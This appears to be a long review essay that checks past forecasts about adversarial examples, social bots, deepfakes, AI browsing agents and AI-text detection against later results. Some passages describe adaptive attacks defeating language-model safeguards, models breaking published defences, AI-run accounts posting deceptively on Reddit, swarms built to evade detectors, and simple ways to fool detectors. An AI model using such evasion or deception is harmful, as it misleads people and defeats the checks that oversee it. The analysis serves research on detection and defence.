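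Safeguards on language models have followed the same pattern. In October 2025, a group including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported that adaptive attacks had defeated 12 recent safeguards, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers on most of these safeguards had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Is detection easier than classification?

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), Florian Tramèr proved the claim in the title, which explains the failure of the ten detectors better than bad luck does.

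Suppose a system labels unaltered pictures correctly and, if an attacker changes a picture by up to 8/255, either rejects it as altered or still labels it correctly. Tramèr showed how to turn this system into a classifier that never rejects a picture and labels pictures correctly despite changes of up to 4/255.

The new classifier receives a picture that an attacker may have altered by up to 4/255. It searches all the pictures within 4/255 of this one until it finds one that the original system accepts, and returns that picture's label. The search always succeeds, because the unaltered picture is within range and the system accepts it. The picture it finds is within 4/255 of the one it received, and so at most 8/255 from the unaltered picture. Since the system accepted a picture within that distance, its label must be correct.

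The search would be impossible in practice, because the number of pictures within 4/255 of a CIFAR-10 photograph can have more than 2,900 digits. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast detector where no fast classifier exists, which is one reason for the "nearly" in the title. It implies that detection and classification are about equally hard if computing time doesn't matter, but not that either is unsolvable.

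The result is mainly useful for checking optimistic claims. If a detector works as well as its designers say, then a classifier must exist that is robust to changes half as large. Tramèr applied this test to more than a dozen published detectors. For all but two, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any that researchers had managed to build. More likely, the designers had not attacked their detectors hard enough.

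### A formal forecast of robustness

Most claims about defences do not include a probability, but in August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, announced forecasts that did. His group had commissioned professional forecasters to answer six questions about AI (Bounded Regret, *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, 2021). Four were about AI capabilities, including the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

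The forecasters used a platform called Hypermind and gave a probability distribution for the best result on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) scored the first year:

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
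| School and professional exams (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Recognizing actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |

If the four questions were unrelated, forecasters with accurate 90% intervals would miss two or more of them only about 5% of the time. But the questions were all about AI, so one mistaken assumption could have made several forecasts wrong. The mathematics result appeared on the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7% and the forecast would have been too high.

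Robustness was the only measure that fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI capabilities were improving faster than safety. The shortfall was 3.8 percentage points, well within the range the forecasters had allowed for, so the evidence on robustness itself was thin.

The prizes were small, averaging about $80 per person for each test, or $20 per forecast. Each test had a pool of $5,000 for all four years, with more of it for the later dates, and 60 to 70 people took part. But a separate group that Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for one forecast also underestimated progress in mathematics, so low pay is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The platform also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may have made some intervals too narrow.

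Scores on *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, suggest where the robustness forecast went wrong. The leaderboard tests each classifier with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and has evaluated more than 120 models. Its package page lists a 2019 model with a robust accuracy of 59.5%. In March 2021 Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues at DeepMind reached 66.6%. The record had therefore been rising by almost four points a year, and the forecasters expected roughly one more year's gain at that rate.

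Instead it seems not to have changed. The winning figure in June 2022 matches the one Rebuffi's model had reached before the contest opened. If his model settled the question, a forecast of no change would have been exactly right.

CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists two models from 2023, with scores of 70.7% and 71.1%. The first appeared that February, so the record passed the forecast for June 2022 about eight months late. The record was still 70.7% at the contest's second deadline, so any forecast for June 2023 that was even half a point above the 2022 forecast was also too high. Steinhardt's review that year covered only the mathematics and exam questions.

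In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record to about 74%. They also studied how robustness increases with larger networks and more training data, and predicted that it would level off near 90%. They estimated that people would do no better than that on the attacked pictures, because an attack within the limit sometimes makes a small photograph ambiguous. They thought it impractical to get far beyond 74% through larger networks and more data alone. This forecast will be useful to check later, though it depends on designers continuing to use similar methods.

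A high score on the leaderboard also doesn't guarantee robustness to future attacks. *RobustBench* invites adaptive attacks on defences whose robustness AutoAttack may have overestimated. *Auto-ART* (2026) warns that rankings based on a fixed set of attacks may be valid only until somebody invents a better attack. It also cites research in which classifiers improved on average across several kinds of attack, while their accuracy against the worst kind was below random guessing. A forecaster could correctly predict scores on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and still be wrong about whether image classifiers were becoming safe to rely on.

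### Stop signs and self-driving cars

Researchers often explained why adversarial examples mattered by describing a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign. In July 2017 Jiajun Lu and colleagues at the University of Illinois replied with *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. They printed altered pictures and photographed them from different distances and angles. The network they tested classified most of the photographs correctly. They concluded that a car would misread an altered sign only from a narrow range of distances and would have many other chances to read it correctly.

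Their paper's claims were more cautious than its title. They wrote that existing attack methods did not work from a moving vehicle, and asked whether anyone could make an object that fooled a network from most viewpoints. If no one could, they thought adversarial examples might have little practical importance.

Athalye, then at OpenAI, answered within a week with a printed picture of a kitten that a classifier mistook for a computer at many sizes and angles. He and his colleagues later 3D-printed a turtle. They calculated its coloring by averaging over many simulated viewpoints, the same technique that later broke the randomized defences. A classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two.

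Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier labeled it a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the frames of a video taken from a moving car. Lu's group objected that a car must also find the sign in the scene, and showed that two standard detection programs still recognized the stickered sign. In 2018 two teams made stop signs that fooled such programs.

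As a technical prediction, "no need to worry" failed almost at once. Lu and colleagues had identified a real weakness in existing attacks, but an attacker who knew about the weakness could design an attack without it. Like the designers of the failed defences, the researchers made the mistake of testing mainly against attacks built for other purposes.

Some attacks have worked on commercial cars. In 2020 researchers at McAfee, the antivirus company, stuck a short strip of tape on a 35 mph sign, and the camera system in a 2016 Tesla read it as 85 mph, causing the car to accelerate. But Ningfei Wang and colleagues, who tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of several commercial cars, reported in 2025 that success rates were much lower overall than earlier research had suggested. One attack worked every time on one system but did not carry over to the others. They attributed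 the lower rates partly to the way some systems remember signs. Once a car has recognized a sign, it may continue to display it even if the camera no longer detects it, so an attacker has to fool the camera from the start.

The societal prediction has been more accurate than the technical one. The well-documented attacks on cars are demonstrations by researchers, and no wave of sabotaged road signs has followed. In April 2026, AISI Japan's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* still listed traffic accidents among the harms that abnormal outputs in automated driving "can cause". That is true, but it can't be scored without a date or a rate. Lu and colleagues were roughly right that drivers had little reason to worry, although their explanation was wrong.

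Saboteurs who want cars to miss a stop sign have easier options than adversarial examples. They can knock the sign over or cover it, as Justin Gilmer and colleagues pointed out in 2018.

### What evaders do in practice

Gilmer's group raised the broader objection that few real evaders have to stay within the 8/255 limit, though it is convenient for comparing defences. The spammers who put their advertisements into pictures added visible noise, because recipients only needed to read the text. After a gunman broadcast his attack on mosques in Christchurch in 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours. It found more than 800 visibly different versions, which people had made by methods such as cropping the picture or filming a screen.

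*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a permanent contest to move research in this direction. Attackers could submit any picture, as long as people agreed on what it showed, and would win if a defender's model confidently gave the wrong answer. The proposal started from the claim that all known machine learning systems make "confident and blatant errors" when attacked.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and technology companies, compared research with practice. In one case, a commercial detector looked for fake login pages by their appearance. On the pages it had difficulty identifying, attackers had used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. Apruzzese and colleagues argued that attackers generally choose the easiest method that works, and that this was why companies had not made defences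 against adversarial examples a priority.

Their evidence is limited because a company can study only the evasions it eventually notices, and carefully calculated changes would be harder to notice than a blurred logo. But simple methods often work, and an evader who has one has little need for gradients. In 2019 researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber evaded Cylance, an antivirus product based on machine learning, by adding text from a video game to the end of malicious files.

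Both sides of the debate about real-world harm therefore had good evidence. The prediction that adversarial examples would keep defeating classifiers was right. More than ten years after Szegedy's paper, the best robust accuracy on small photographs was still only about 74%. But people who inferred that criminals would soon use adversarial examples on a large scale overlooked easier methods.

Calculated attacks may become easier to carry out. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since each one had to fit a particular defence. Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested this by asking language models to break published defences without human help. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the defences that resembled tidy classroom exercises and 30% of those in researchers' original code. An earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75%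 of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The prediction was thus partly wrong after five years. Designers can use such models to test a defence before they publish it, and evaders with no training in machine learning can use them too.

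## Bots on social networks and the web

Researchers who study social networks rarely know for certain which accounts are bots, whereas those who attack an image classifier know the right label for every picture. A social bot is a program that runs a social media account, and many are built to pass as people. Some are harmless, such as those that repost news. Others advertise, inflate somebody's follower count or make a political opinion look more popular than it is.

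### Two ways to find fake accounts

One approach is to check each account for signs of automation. Researchers at Indiana University released a tool of this kind for Twitter in May 2014 and later renamed it Botometer. As Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) explain in *BotOrNot*, the tool uses more than 1,000 features of an account, including when the account posts, how many followers its contacts have and how emotional its language is. To learn which features suggest a bot, the tool was trained on 15,000 examples of bots and 15,000 of people.

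The other approach uses the links between accounts. SybilGuard, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues presented in 2006, is based on the assumption that anyone can create fake accounts and link them to one another, but few real people will accept links from strangers. The fakes should then form a dense cluster with few links to everyone else. SybilGuard searches for the boundary using random walks, which move repeatedly from an account to one of its contacts. If 1,000 fakes have 20,000 links among themselves and 100 to real people, a walk inside the cluster will leave it on about one step in 400.

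Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) tested this assumption in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, using about 660,000 fake accounts that Renren, then China's largest social network, had caught. At least 70% of them had no link to any other fake. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, with about 135,000 links among themselves and 9.8 million to other users. Each step of a random walk within that group would have a 97% chance of leaving it.

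Real people accepted only 26% of the friend requests from fake accounts, but the fake accounts sent so many that this was enough. SybilGuard and three similar systems had worked in tests on real networks, but researchers had added the clusters of fake accounts to those networks.

Yang and colleagues built a detector based on behavior instead. It checked how many friend requests an account sent, how many people accepted them and whether the account's friends knew one another. On 1,000 fake and 1,000 real accounts, it caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real ones. At that false positive rate, it would wrongly flag about 600,000 of Renren's 120 million users, nearly as many as all the known fakes. Renren used a version that adjusted its own thresholds, which helped it ban about 100,000 accounts in six months.

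### Early forecasts and a contest

Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, including several of Botometer's developers, posted *The Rise of Social Bots* online in 2014 and published it in a journal in 2016. They wrote that bots were becoming more human-like and expected "an arms race similar to that observed for spam", which would end only when early detection made deception expensive enough. They also suggested that people might come to live in "a world populated mostly by bots".

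The forecast of an arms race was correct but fairly easy to make, since the article that made it described bots and detectors already adapting to each other. The forecast of a world full of bots had no date or measure.

In early 2015 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a four-week contest to find bots that were trying to influence a Twitter discussion about vaccines. The six teams received records of 7,038 accounts, including the 39 bots they had to find. Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues (2016) report in *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* that five teams found all 39, with at most nine wrong guesses each. The sixth found 38 but made 56 wrong guesses. The winner, a company called Sentimetrix, finished on day 16 with one wrong guess.

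These are excellent results for a base rate of about 0.6%, but the contest gave the teams help they would not have had on Twitter. The organizers knew who ran each bot and told a team immediately whether a guess was right. Sentimetrix found its first four bots by inspecting suspicious accounts, then searched for others like them. No team found methods like SybilGuard's useful. Subrahmanian and colleagues predicted that machine learning alone would not be enough against new kinds of bots and that people would still have to guide the search.

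### Bots that people could not spot

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) challenged earlier research's assumption that people could easily recognize bots in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*. They had found almost 1,000 accounts promoting a candidate for mayor of Rome. Each had a stolen photograph, an invented biography and thousands of followers, and posted a few quotations or songs a day. But whenever the candidate tweeted, all of them retweeted him within minutes.

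The researchers paid 247 people to classify these accounts and others, with at least three people judging each one. By majority vote, they recognized 91% of the older, simpler bots but only 24% of the newer ones, and mistook 8% of real people for bots. Twitter had suspended fewer than 5% of the accounts in each of three newer groups, compared with 99% in one group of simple spammers. Not all the newer bots were hard to detect, though. Botometer caught 21% of the Rome bots but 95% of a group advertising products on Amazon.

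Cresci and colleagues recommended judging accounts in groups. Their method encodes each account's actions as a string of letters, such as one letter for a tweet and another for a retweet, and looks for long sequences that many accounts share. It caught 97% of the Rome bots and 86% of the Amazon ones. Cresci and colleagues predicted that a large enough group of bots would always leave traces of automation, however sophisticated each bot was, because the bots share a goal.

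The comparison favored their method, though, because they had decided which accounts were bots by looking for similar behavior, which is also how the method detects them. Both the labeling and the method could have missed a bot that acted independently.

Cresci (2020) reviewed more than 230 detectors in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* and found that 2018 was the first year in which new methods for judging groups of accounts outnumbered new methods for judging single accounts. He forecast that from 2021 researchers would publish more than one paper a day on social bots. This forecast has a date and a threshold, but it is about researchers rather than bots. He also wrote that the most sophisticated malicious accounts were "bound to become indistinguishable from one another", and probably from legitimate accounts too. He did not say when this would happen or who would be unable to tell the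 accounts apart.

### The dispute over ground truth

By 2020 many social scientists were using Botometer to count bots in discussions of elections or vaccines. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer's scores on 4,134 accounts known to be bots or people. They collected scores for three months and found them imprecise, especially for accounts in German.

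In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots and found no bots among them. They concluded that such studies had investigated false positives.

That is strong evidence against the studies they checked, but it depends on people being able to recognize a bot, and the people Cresci's team paid had missed three-quarters of the newer ones. Gallwitz and Kreil also defined a social bot narrowly, as an automated account used to manipulate public opinion, so an account that automatically posts football scores would not count.

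Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for detectors' high scores in published tests in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. In the data that Cresci's team released in 2017, a single yes-or-no question could separate bots from people with 98% accuracy. One question that worked was whether the account had used the word "earthquake", because the real people in the data came from an earlier project that had contacted Twitter users who mentioned earthquakes. A detector could therefore get a nearly perfect score without learning anything about bots.

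Hays and colleagues then trained each detector on nine of ten collections and tested it on the tenth. Each detector's score was the average of the share of bots and the share of people it classified correctly, so guessing would score 50%. On seven of the ten collections, the detectors scored between 52% and 62%. They did better on the other three, which shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. The detectors used only a few simple counts, such as the number of followers, so the result does not show that Botometer would do as badly.

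Botometer's developers acknowledged some problems before most of this criticism appeared. *Developments in the arms race between social bots and AI countermeasures* (2019) reported that users could seriously misunderstand Botometer's scores, and said that new bots made updates necessary. But the developers also defended the tool. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) quotes them as saying that it "has been extensively validated in the field", and they pointed to the many researchers who had used it.

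Other researchers' use of a bot detector is weak evidence that it works if they had no independent way to identify bots. For example, *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of Twitter during the COVID-19 pandemic, cited an AUC of 0.99 to support its use of Botometer. An AUC of 0.99 means that a randomly chosen bot in the test data would score higher than a randomly chosen person 99% of the time. It does not measure how many people in a different discussion would score above the usual threshold of 0.5.

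In *Social Bots* (2023), a guide for researchers, members of the Botometer team conceded that the tool could fail on unfamiliar kinds of accounts and advised users to label some of their own data as a check. They thereby accepted much of the criticism of how social scientists had used Botometer. But they maintained that bots "remain prevalent", a claim that Gallwitz and Kreil's findings call into question.

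### How many bots did Twitter have?

Estimates of the share of bots on Twitter varied widely:

| Who made the estimate | Estimate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, in a filing that Subrahmanian and colleagues cite | About 8.5% | All users |
| Researchers whom Cresci cites, for 2017 | About 15% | Active accounts |
| Researchers whom Cresci cites, in 2019 | 71% | Users who mentioned trending US stocks |
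| Twitter, during its sale to Elon Musk | Under 5% | Users it could earn money from |
| Musk, during the same sale | Much more than 5% | Unclear |

The figures do not all describe the same users, but even estimates for the same group could differ because of detector errors. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 10% of the people. It flags 450 bots and 950 people, so a researcher who counts flags will report that 14% of the accounts are bots. If there were no bots, the researcher would still report 10%. An estimate of about 15% is therefore compatible with a true figure of 5%.

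A researcher who knew the detector's error rates on a random sample of Twitter accounts could correct the estimate of how many are bots. But measuring those error rates requires knowing which accounts in the sample are bots. Twitter had private data that might have helped, but it had a commercial reason to report a low number, while Musk had a reason to claim a high one because he was trying to get out of the purchase.

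A 2017 forecast that a quarter of Twitter's active accounts would be bots by 2022 would have had a date and a threshold, but nobody outside the company could have checked it. Outsiders could have checked a forecast of the share of accounts in a fixed sample that would score above 0.5 on a particular version of Botometer, but that would partly have been a forecast of Botometer's mistakes. Email providers had an easier task because they could ask recipients whether a message was spam.

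### Lost data and language models

In 2023 Twitter ended the free data access that outside researchers had relied on. Botometer could no longer score new activity, so any forecast that depended on its future scores could no longer be tested.

Researchers continued to use older data. In June 2026, *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* described a 2025 detector that had achieved the best results on TwiBot-22, a collection of nearly a million labeled accounts. TwiBot-22 was released a few months before ChatGPT, so a good score on it is poor evidence of how well a detector would recognize accounts run by current language models.

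Ferrara admitted in *The History of Digital Spam* (2019) that there was no systematic way to survey bots that used AI. Researchers looked at what public AI systems could do and assumed that spammers with enough incentive would use them. Herley criticized this kind of reasoning in computer security, but such bots did appear. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, two members of the Botometer team, found 1,140 Twitter accounts that seemed to post text from ChatGPT. Yang and Menczer found the accounts because some had carelessly posted the model's refusals to answer, so they would have missed more careful operators.

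In 2025 members of a Reddit debating forum learned that researchers at the University of Zurich had used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there over several months. The experiment shows that AI-run accounts can take part in a discussion among people who have not agreed to talk to them, but not how common such accounts are, because the researchers created these themselves.

### The warning about AI swarms

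In 2026 *Science* published a warning about malicious AI swarms by 22 researchers and public figures, including Menczer and the journalist Maria Ressa. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) had posted a version online as *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities, pursue shared goals, vary what they write, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision.

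Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to evade detectors that look for suspiciously similar accounts, because each agent can post different text at different times. This conflicts with the 2017 prediction that large groups of bots will always leave traces. Researchers could test both predictions by running group detectors on simulated swarms, and Schroeder and colleagues recommend such simulations. The result would depend partly on whether the swarm's designer knew how the detector worked.

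Most of their statements about harm say what swarms "could" or "may" do, and they describe these explicitly as conditional claims. Some would be easier to score than others:

| Prediction | What could settle it | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|
| One operator could run thousands of AI personas | A documented case | It can come true, but without a deadline it can't fail |
| Swarms will evade detectors that look for synchronized accounts | The share that a named detector catches, at a fixed false positive rate | Yes, once someone names a detector and a date |
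| Attention may shift toward celebrities and political elites | The share of views that go to the largest accounts | Partly, because the cause of a shift would be hard to establish |
| Swarms could make people accept "emergency" measures, such as postponed elections | No agreed measure | No |

Schroeder and colleagues themselves report some evidence against the societal predictions. During Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that people ran that operation, which limited its speed and scale, and that AI could remove those limits. That is plausible, but more messages would not necessarily reach or persuade more people.

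They call defence "a persistent arms race" and do not expect to prevent manipulation entirely, so they want to make it more expensive and riskier for the people behind it. Ferrara and colleagues had also thought the contest would depend on the cost of deception.

### Is most web traffic automated?

The suggestion that bots would outnumber people is easier to check for web traffic than for social networks. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) cites an estimate that bots produced 51% of web traffic in 2024. But Incapsula, a web security company, had already put the figure at 61.5% in 2013, the year before Ferrara and colleagues posted their article. Either the automated share fell between those years or the two estimates are not comparable.

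Security companies that publish such figures mainly see their own customers' websites, and often sell bot protection. Bots' share of traffic can also differ from their share of visitors. If one program requests 1,000 pages and 100 people read five pages each, two-thirds of the traffic is automated, but 100 of the 101 visitors are human.

Figures for AI bots are also easy to misread. Wang and colleagues cite a figure of 38.7% from the internet company Cloudflare both as the share of the top million websites that AI bots visited in 2024 and as AI bots' share of all web traffic. The first is far more plausible, because they also report that AI bots made up only 8.7% of traffic to web pages in 2025.

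### Recognizing AI browsing agents

An AI browsing agent does tasks by operating an ordinary web browser. Wang and colleagues built a website to record how seven such agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Their detector, FP-Agent, classified each visitor as a person or one of the seven agents.

Detection based on browser details, such as fonts and screen size, had an F1 score of only 0.82, partly because several agents had identical details. Detection based on typing, scrolling and mouse movements had a nearly perfect score of 0.999. People moved the mouse continuously between clicks, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the target. ChatGPT Agent sometimes identified its computer as a Mac but pasted text with the Windows keyboard shortcut.

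The detector was less reliable on tasks it had not seen in training. Its score fell as low as 0.63 when it used behavior alone, but stayed above 0.93 when it also used the browser details. It also covered only those seven agents, none of which was trying to evade detection.

At least one clue was easy to change. In the forum task, the researchers asked the agents to type their text one key at a time. Claude, Anthropic's agent, did so, although it normally fills in a whole field at once. Its keystrokes were still far too fast for a person, but a designer could slow them down. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race in which the differences between agents and people may shrink. They give no date, but anyone could check the prediction by running the same test on later agents.

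They also tried Cloudflare's free bot controls for websites, which fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because it identifies itself.

### From blocking bots to identifying them

Many websites no longer want to block every bot. A shop may welcome an agent that buys something for a customer, and a publisher may let an AI company copy its articles for a fee. These websites need to know whose bot is visiting.

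Some companies that sell bot detection have adopted Web Bot Auth, a form of provenance in which an agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests. A website can check the signature to confirm who operates the agent, and can refuse operators whose agents have caused trouble. As with email authentication, a signature does not show that its owner is honest.

Signing is voluntary, and at least four of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested did not sign. A website that admits people and signed agents must still work out whether an unsigned visitor is a person, so Wang and colleagues recommend using a detector like theirs alongside signatures.

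Websites could avoid that problem by asking people to identify themselves as well. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger provenance one of the most promising defences against swarms, but they warn that millions of people online lack identification and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They suggest letting people prove that they are human without revealing who they are, because dissidents and whistleblowers may need to stay anonymous.

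## AI-generated text, images and video

A deepfake is a video, picture or recording in which a machine learning program makes people appear to say or do things they never did. Scientific American traces the name to a Reddit account that posted face-swapped pornography in late 2017. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and teachers, editors and courts soon wanted to know whether a person had written what they were reading. Experts made forecasts about both technologies, and several can now be checked.

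### Deepfake forecasts that have come due

In June 2018 a group of AI researchers bet on whether a deepfake would cause a political scandal that year. According to *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018), those who bet yes would win Manhattans and those who bet no would win tiki drinks. Rebecca Crootof, a Yale law researcher, bet yes. According to Political Wire (2018), she would win if a deepfake disrupted an election campaign somewhere in the world and got more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it, all by the end of December.

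No known video met those terms, so the sceptics won. The bet was easy to score because it had a threshold and a date. However, only exposed deepfakes counted, so the sceptics would also have won if a deepfake had met the terms without being detected.

The Outline reports that when the first face-swapping software appeared, an expert thought an easy-to-use version might follow within a year or two, but a programmer on Reddit made one in two months. In early 2018, researchers built a detector that looked for unrealistic blinking, but deepfakes with normal blinking appeared soon after they published the method.

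Hao Li, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who made deepfakes himself, gave the best-known timetable for perfect deepfakes. On 20 September 2019 he told CNBC that "perfectly real" deepfakes were six to twelve months away. Business Insider reported that he had previously said "a few years" and had shortened his estimate partly because of Zao, a popular Chinese face-swapping app. In WBUR's *Perfect Deepfake Tech Could Arrive Sooner Than Expected* (2019), he said that "the best possible algorithm will not be able to distinguish" a perfect deepfake from a real video.

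Li's deadline was September 2020. That June, Facebook announced the results of a contest to detect deepfakes. The winning program classified 65% of previously unseen clips correctly, which was poor but better than guessing, and nobody had shown a video that no program could recognize. The most convincing deepfakes of the period, a series imitating Tom Cruise, appeared in early 2021 and required a skilled impersonator and weeks of work per clip. On the available evidence, Li's forecast had not come true by its deadline, though a truly undetectable video would have gone unnoticed.

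Li was closer to the truth about viewers. A 2024 review of 56 papers found that people identified deepfakes correctly about 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Li also told WBUR that nobody needs deepfakes to spread disinformation and that he did not consider them the real threat, a judgment that has proved more accurate than his timetable.

### Warnings about elections

Most warnings about elections were too vague to score. In *Experts say deepfakes could swing the 2020 election*, Benson imagined a fake video that changed the result of the US election, but wrote that he was not predicting it would happen. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, forecast that people would weaponize deepfake videos in 2019, but did not say how to measure this.

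A play-money prediction market on the 2024 US campaign was more specific. *Will there be a major deepfake scandal* shows a 26% probability that a deepfake meant to influence the election would reach at least 100,000 voters and still convince many people after journalists had debunked it. A participant pointed out that phone calls using a fake recording of Joe Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary had reached at most about 25,000 voters. The condition about convincing many people is hard to settle because the market did not define "many".

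Later counts suggest that the more alarming warnings about 2024 were wrong. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. They judged that people could have produced most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta, the owner of Facebook, reported that during major elections, AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. Meta had reasons to play the problem down, and neither count includes deepfakes that nobody noticed. But a deepfake that reached enough people to change an election would be hard to overlook.

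### The first text detectors

OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, in November 2019, along with a detector that recognized about 95% of its output. The company did not think the detector was accurate enough to be used alone, and expected detection to become harder as models got larger.

Its expectation was right about old detectors but wrong about detection in general. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested a detector trained on GPT-2's output against text from 2025 models. It wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on the genre, and missed up to 51% of AI passages. But newer detectors recognize unedited text from far larger models more reliably than OpenAI's detector recognized GPT-2's.

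The prediction looked right for several years. In January 2023 OpenAI released a classifier that, in the company's own tests, caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. Even if half of all texts were AI-written, about a quarter of the texts it flagged would have been human-written. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

Other detectors wrongly flagged some writers' work even more often. Schnell describes an experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. Several early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a sequence of words. AI text tends to have low perplexity, but so does the writing of people with a limited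 vocabulary. When Liang's group used ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the false positive rate fell to 11.6%.

Detectors can avoid this bias. Schnell also cites a study in which researchers trained detectors specifically on graduate admissions test essays. These detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native writers.

In 2024 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania released RAID, a collection of more than 10 million human-written and AI-generated documents for testing detectors. Penn Engineering's *Detecting Machine-Generated Text* reports that detectors trained on ChatGPT's output were mostly useless on text from Llama, Meta's model, and that those trained on news did badly on recipes. Adding spaces or substituting look-alike letters defeated some detectors. The researchers concluded that detectors were not yet robust enough to be of much use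 to society.

### A limit on every detector

While detectors were performing this badly, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) gave a mathematical reason to expect no improvement. Its argument uses total variation distance (TV), which measures how much two sources of text differ. TV is half the sum, over every possible text, of the size of the difference between the probability that a person writes that text and the probability that the AI system does. It is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often and 1 if they have no texts in common.

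At any threshold, a detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, for example, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Averaging the highest possible true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives a limit on the AUROC, which is another name for the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random AI text above a random human one:

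AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At TV = 0.2, the limit is 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Catching 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The limit restricts the accuracy of every detector, which Cohen's proof about viruses did not do. The limit also quantifies Bowers's 2002 argument about spam that imitates ordinary mail.

The theorem does not give a value for TV. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that as models improve, they imitate people more closely and TV shrinks. They acknowledged that measuring TV precisely is extremely difficult because the number of possible texts is so large. As evidence, they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compared how often sequences of these groups occurred in human text and in the output of four sizes of GPT-2. The larger models were closer to human text.

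GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word in human writing, which rewards imitation. Companies train today's chat models further to make them helpful, and this also gives them a recognizable style. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites research in which commercial detectors mistook the output of base models, which lack this further training, for human writing. A model can therefore become much more capable without becoming harder to detect.

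### The reply about longer texts

A month after the paper appeared, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues accepted the theorem but rejected the pessimistic conclusion in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). They pointed out that total variation increases when a detector sees more text from the same source.

Suppose that an AI system uses a certain phrase in 60% of its passages and people use it in 40% of theirs. If the passages differ in no other way, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2, and a detector given one passage will be wrong 40% of the time. If the detector is given 100 passages from one source, the phrase will appear in about 60 of them if the source is AI and about 40 if it is human, so a detector with a threshold of 50 will be wrong only about 2% of the time.

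Chakraborty and colleagues showed that the number of samples needed to reach a given AUROC, ε, grows in proportion to this expression:

(1 / TV²) × log(1 / (1 − ε))

Halving the total variation distance between human and AI text quadruples the number of samples needed for detection. In one experiment, giving a simple detector two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. Paraphrasing the AI text lowered performance by about 15%, but longer texts still improved detection.

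The simplest version of Chakraborty and colleagues' result assumes that the samples are independent and all come from the same source. An account with thousands of posts may come close to meeting this assumption, but a student's essay does not, because its sentences depend on one another and the student may have written only some of them. The researchers extended the result to dependent samples, but detection then requires more of them. A teacher with one essay cannot collect a hundred more, and an evader can mix sources or change models halfway through.

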